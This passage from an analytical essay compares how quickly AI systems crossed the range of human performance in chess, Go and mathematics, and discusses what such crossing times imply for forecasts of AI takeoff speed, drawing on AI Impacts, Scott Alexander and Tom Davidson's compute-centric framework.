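| Minerva | June 2022 | 33.6% | 50.3% (64 attempts) |
| GPT-4 | December 2023 | 52.9% | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, mathematical version | May 2024 | 80.6% | 91.1% (256 attempts) |
| o1 | September 2024 | 94.8% | – |

o1 came 27 months after Minerva, which suggests a crossing time of about two years, but Minerva's score used many attempts and o1's used one. Allowing many attempts at both ends gives 23 months, from Minerva to Gemini. With a single attempt at both ends, the crossing starts with GPT-4 and took between 9 and 18 months, depending on whether the start is OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 or Google's report of GPT-4's score.

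o1's score comes from a subset of 500 problems, as *HARP* (2024), a paper on a similar test, points out. That is still enough to place it above 90 percent with reasonable confidence.

#### One person at each end

The human scores are a much bigger weakness than the models' scores. Each end of the human range is one person's result on 20 problems. Someone who gets 8 of 20 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 19 to 64 percent, and someone who gets 18 right could have one from about 68 to 99 percent.

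Starting from a different student would also change the crossing time. A student who was indifferent to mathematics scored 65 percent. In OpenAI's comparison, its earlier model GPT-4o scored below that, at 60.3 percent, while o1 scored above 90, so starting from this student could cut the crossing time to months.

The opposite correction is probably more important. A PhD student in computer science is not a beginner at mathematics, and most adults would probably score below 40 percent. If so, models entered the human range before Minerva, and crossing the full range took longer than two years.

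The top of the range is also too low. The gold medallist made only small arithmetic errors, and Hendrycks and colleagues think an expert with enough time could score 100 percent. The test can't show whether a model is better than the best mathematicians, so measuring the later part of the crossing requires harder problems.

#### From olympiads to open problems

In July 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had officially reached the gold-medal standard at that year's olympiad (cited in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, 2025). *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes how existing models could reach the same standard on the same problems by checking and revising their solutions. If a gold medal at the contest itself marks the upper end of the human range, AI crossed that range in about three years, starting from Minerva.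 A gold medal is still below superhuman level, since roughly the top twelfth of contestants win one.

FrontierMath, a test from the research group Epoch AI, goes beyond school mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the most difficult part of the test, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent on it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reports in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* (2026).

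The two scores are for slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 12 of the tier's problems and removed 7, leaving 43. These changes explain only part of the rise. Even if the best model of 2025 could have solved all 12 corrected problems, its score would have been only about a third. Tier 4 can't give a crossing time without scores from people, but it shows that models went from failing nearly all of a set of research-level problems to solving nearly all of them in 14 months.

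Open problems allow a different comparison with humans, because no one has solved them. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several that AI systems helped to settle in 2026. On 19 July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a 1939 claim about which polynomial functions have polynomial inverses. Alpöge said the discovery came from using the AI model Claude Fable 5. Mathematicians had failed to settle the conjecture for more than 80 years, so the result exceeds the human record on this problem.

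It came about four years after Minerva passed the PhD student's score. Four years is a reasonable estimate of how long AI took to get from a competent student's level to results that no human had achieved, but it may not hold for AI working alone. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that it is unclear how much human mathematicians guided such results.

Famous results are also a selective record, because people rarely announce failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to correct for this by choosing 68 open questions in advance from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They gave five AI models $300 of computing per question, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 percent), and the other four models solved none. GPT-6 Astra therefore exceeded the human record on two problems but failed on the other 66 within that budget.

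## What the crossing times imply about takeoff

If general AI moves through the human range as slowly as machines did in board games, people will have years to adapt to it. Whether to expect another slow crossing depends on why the earlier ones were slow.

A crossing time is a distance divided by a speed:

crossing time = width of the human range / speed of progress

In chess, the human range was about 2,100 Elo points wide and programs gained an average of 43 points a year, so they took 49 years to cross it. At ten times that speed, crossing the same range would take less than five years, and at a hundred times, about six months. A past crossing time therefore predicts a future one only if the width of the range and the speed of progress both stay the same.

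AI Impacts acknowledges that future AI may not cross the human range at the same speed as past AI. Its background rate is a weaker guide to the future if performance starts to improve in a very different way, such as through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research needed to build better AI. The group adds that the size of the human range relative to the range below it should still be informative. That is true if progress speeds up equally at every level, because the time AI takes to reach the human range and the time it takes to cross it then shrink by the same proportion.

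But recursive self-improvement would speed up progress mostly within the human range and above it, because AI can take over research only once it has some of a human researcher's abilities. AI could take decades to reach the bottom of the human range and months to cross it, even if the range is as wide as the board games suggest.

### Why similar brains perform so differently

A wide range of human performance is puzzling if all human brains have nearly the same design. AI Impacts' explanation starts with harmful mutations, which appear in every generation. Natural selection takes time to remove them, so every population carries some. The number depends on how often mutations occur, how much harm the average one does and how strongly selection favours intelligence.

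The group compares such mutations to breaking a random part of a machine. Breaking a part usually makes the machine worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has much the same structure as a healthy one, but that similarity doesn't imply that AI could easily get from the first to the second.

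AI Impacts suggests that evidence about what raises human intelligence would be more informative. If human intelligence were rising quickly because of new features in the brain's design, such improvements would probably be easy to find. If people became much smarter by spending more energy on thinking, making an AI larger would probably help a lot.

Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that mutations explain why people differ, but not why machines took so long to get from the level of an average person to that of Einstein. That gap still seems far smaller than the one between a mouse and an average person. He considered three other explanations and used self-driving cars as a test. In 2017, his impression was that the cars had stalled somewhere between the worst human drivers and the best.

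One possibility is that human brains are not built for chess. Alexander imagines a girl whose powerful gaming computer can run only Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks, and it does only a few sums a second, however fast the computer is. People may play chess in a similarly roundabout way, with the best players using much more of their brain's power than the worst. The human range would then be wide in chess but narrow in the skills brains evolved for. Driving counts against this, since it relies on recognising objects and moving among them, which brains evolved to do. Progress in self-driving cars still stalled between the level of bad drivers and that of good ones.

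Alternatively, humans may be so far above other animals that even small differences between people are large by comparison. Alexander illustrates this with an invented scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to get from zero to the chimpanzee and kept the same pace, it would reach the village idiot after 12½ years and take another 37½ to reach Einstein.

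This explanation fits driving, because it implies that the human range is wide in every skill. But the evidence for it is weak. Alexander notes that brain volume ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 men, while chimpanzees have 275 to 500. He says the gap between the largest and smallest human brains is about the same as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimpanzee's. By his figures, the gap between humans is somewhat smaller, at 450 cubic centimetres against at least 550, and brain volume is only a rough guide to intelligence.

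The explanation is also less reassuring than it seems, because AI could quickly cross even a very wide human range. If evolution raised humans that far above chimpanzees in a short time, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design works. Alexander compares intelligence to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but easy to make bigger by adding hydrogen.

Alexander's remaining suggestion is that machines are rarely at human level in any simple sense. They are far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, and the average falls in the human range. Driving is a good example, because self-driving cars already reacted faster than people and didn't get lost, but coped badly with icy roads and animals. He was still surprised by how often the average fell within the human range, when it could have been far above or below.

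### Which contests people stage

A reader called alexsloat answered in the comments on Alexander's essay that people compare themselves with machines only when both have a plausible chance of winning. No one holds contests between people and computers at compiling spreadsheets or charming voters.

This kind of selection would also make crossing times look longer than they usually are. Suppose machines take two years to cross the human range on half of all tasks and forty years on the other half, with starting dates spread evenly over time. On any given day, a slow task is twenty times as likely as a fast one to be in the human range. Someone who studied only the tasks where people and machines were currently competing would find almost only slow crossings. They would miss tasks like arithmetic, which Grace listed as a fast exception.

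This kind of selection matters less for chess and draughts, because programmers chose those games when their programs could barely play. But competitive games may be unusual because they need large differences in skill to support grades, ratings and a world championship. The tasks with the best records of human performance are therefore likely to have wide human ranges. The much shorter crossings in image recognition and mathematics are consistent with this.

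### Training or talent

Much of the human range in Go is the gap between people who have studied the game and people who have not. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Inference cost limits the impact of ever larger models* argued that AI took decades to cross the human range in Go only if that range runs from people who don't play at all to people who have trained extensively. The commenter guessed that an average person could reach a few amateur dan with enough practice. Among people who had all trained hard, an unusually bad player and the best in the world might be about ten stones apart.

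Ten stones is about a quarter of the 38 grades between a beginner and the top professionals. If machines had improved at an even pace over Grace's 30 years, they would have crossed this ten-stone range in about eight years. The actual time is uncertain, but it must be less than twenty years, because the best program of 1997 was still several grades below the bottom of the range.

The narrower range may be the better guide to general AI. Developers can train an AI on most of what people have written about a subject, so it need not stay at novice level for long. AI Impacts similarly conceded that general intelligence might behave differently from single skills, because training may affect it less.

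The same reader thought that AlphaGo's six-month jump past the professionals came mostly from a rapid increase in research effort. General AI would be less likely to jump like this, because investment would already be very high by the time AI approached the level of an average person, leaving less room to increase it. So although the training objection narrows the human range, the reader's explanation of the jump is a reason to expect steadier progress across it.

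#### How wide is the range without training?

People who think talent alone produces a wide range point out that most people could have contributed nothing to general relativity or to the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. On such tasks, an average person seems closer to a chimpanzee than to the best human. Critics call this argument circular because these tasks are famous for being ones that only the very best people could do, so nearly everyone would fail at them even if the human range were narrow. A fairer comparison would look at how much people of different abilities contribute to a whole field, such as mathematical research.

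In 1935, the psychologist David Wechsler compared the best and worst people out of every thousand on abilities with an absolute scale, including running. The best were often only two or three times as good as the worst. These ratios are weak evidence of how hard it is to get from the worst score to the best, even though they suggest a narrow range. Doubling the quality of a machine's ideas may be harder than doubling its speed or memory.

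Learning speed is a better test of talent, because everyone starts without practice. A psychology experiment from the 1960s measured how many attempts it took to learn to pick the odd one out of a set of objects:

| Learner | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| Monkeys | 1,470 |
| Chimpanzees | 1,310 |
| Children aged four to six | 760 |
| The best human learners | 138 |

The children needed about 620 more attempts than the best learners, and the monkeys needed about 710 more than the children. The human range is therefore nearly as wide as the gap between monkeys and children in absolute terms, and wider in relative terms, since the best learners were 5½ times as fast as the children, who were about twice as fast as the monkeys. This gives some support to AI Impacts' view that the range is wide even without training. However, the evidence comes from a single old experiment on one simple task,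 and small children are a poor substitute for the least able adults.

### One task or all tasks

Even reliable crossing times for every task would not give the length of a takeoff, because AI reaches human level at different tasks in different decades. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson tries to estimate how long the whole transition will take, from AI being able to automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020.

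Davidson measures the distance in "effective compute", the amount of computing used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. A new method that gets the same result with half as much computing doubles effective compute. The "effective FLOP gap" is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all the tasks than AI that can do 20 percent of them. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.) Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times, but he considers anything from about 10 to 100 million times plausible.

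The time this takes is again a distance divided by a speed. If effective compute grows about threefold a year, a 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. Davidson then accounts for AI speeding up research as it takes over more of the work.

| Davidson's calculation | Years from 20 to 100 percent of tasks |
|---|---|
| Human investment only | about 8 |
| AI also does part of the research | about 5 |
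| Median when the inputs vary | about 3 |

His simulations give a 10 percent chance that the approach to human level takes less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 12½. His best guess is that the next stage, from AI that matches professionals at every cognitive task to AI that far surpasses them, takes less than a year.

#### Using the human range to measure the gap

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* uses the human range as one kind of evidence about the gap. It puts the world's best Go player about 2,800 Elo points above an intermediate amateur. Each doubling of the computing used to train AlphaGo added roughly 300 to 700 points, so crossing that range takes between four and nine doublings, or 16 to about 500 times as much computing. If the computing used for training grew threefold a year, the crossing would take roughly two and a half to five and a half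 years, far less than the decades in Grace's record.

Much of the difference comes from the speed. Go programmers had to invent better methods, while Davidson's calculation adds computing power to a method that already works. His calculation is still rough. The LessWrong reader guessed that ten stones would require a model about 1,000 times larger, which implies a wider gap than Davidson's for a probably smaller difference in skill.

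Davidson also estimates the width of the human range from brain size. Studies suggest a brain 10 percent larger adds about 4.5 IQ points. He extrapolates, in a step he calls heroic, that a brain ten times larger would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. Training an AI model ten times larger might take 10 to 100 times as much computing. If the comparison between brains and AI holds, the human range is narrow when measured by development effort, as Yudkowsky thought.

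One reviewer thinks that ranges within a single task are the wrong kind of evidence. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer argues that they can mislead in both directions:

- They can overstate the gap, because they include skill with no economic value. Only the very best Go players can make a living from the game, and the lower levels partly reflect how much people have practised and how much they care.
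- They can understate it, because some tasks are far harder for AI than others. AI had already crossed the human range at many tasks before it had begun to cross it at others.

Davidson partly agrees. He writes that crossing the human range at one task is easier than crossing it at every valuable task, and he gives a second figure for Go based on a range that starts just below professional level. That range is about 1,400 points, half the size of the first.

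The reviewer prefers the roboticist Hans Moravec's image of AI as a tide rising over a landscape of human tasks, with the tasks that are harder for AI on higher ground. The length of a takeoff depends on the difference in height between the easiest and hardest valuable tasks, which crossing times for single tasks don't measure. AI could take only months to cross the human range on any one task and still take decades to cross it on all of them.

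The economic effects could still arrive suddenly. Davidson gives an example in which 100 small tasks make up all the jobs in an economy, and each job involves 90 of them. If employers find it impractical to use AI in a job until it can do 80 of that job's 90 tasks, AI has almost no effect until it can do most of the 100, and then nearly every job becomes automatable at about the same time.

### When AI does the research

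*AI Futures Model*, a December 2025 forecast from the AI Futures Project, notes that computing and training methods had both improved faster than Davidson expected. His model originally gave 2040 as the date for AI that can do all cognitive tasks, but with updated settings it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The newer model deals directly with the human range in AI research. It starts with an "automated coder", an AI that can replace a project's entire programming staff. It then estimates how long AI will take to match the best human researcher in "research taste", which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results.

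The model sets the width of that range by assuming that the value of a researcher's ideas grows exponentially with skill, by a factor of about 3.7 for every three standard deviations. Someone three standard deviations above the average is better than all but about one in 700 people. The evidence that this pattern holds among human researchers includes a survey with only 12 responses, and the developers warn against relying heavily on that survey.

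To estimate the speed, the developers look at how quickly AI has improved on various other measures. This is close to AI Impacts' original inference, since it uses past progress to predict how fast AI will cross a range it hasn't yet crossed. But the model also includes AI's effect on its own development. As taste improves, each experiment yields more, which speeds up further improvement. The model also accounts for two things that slow improvement, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and the limited computing for experiments.

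If better taste outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas, each doubling of ability takes less time than the last. The simulations therefore range from a takeoff of a few months to one that stalls until more computing becomes available. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters behind the model, adjusted its results for factors it leaves out. He gave a 30 percent chance that AI would go from automated coder to far beyond the best humans within a year, and a 60 percent chance within three years.
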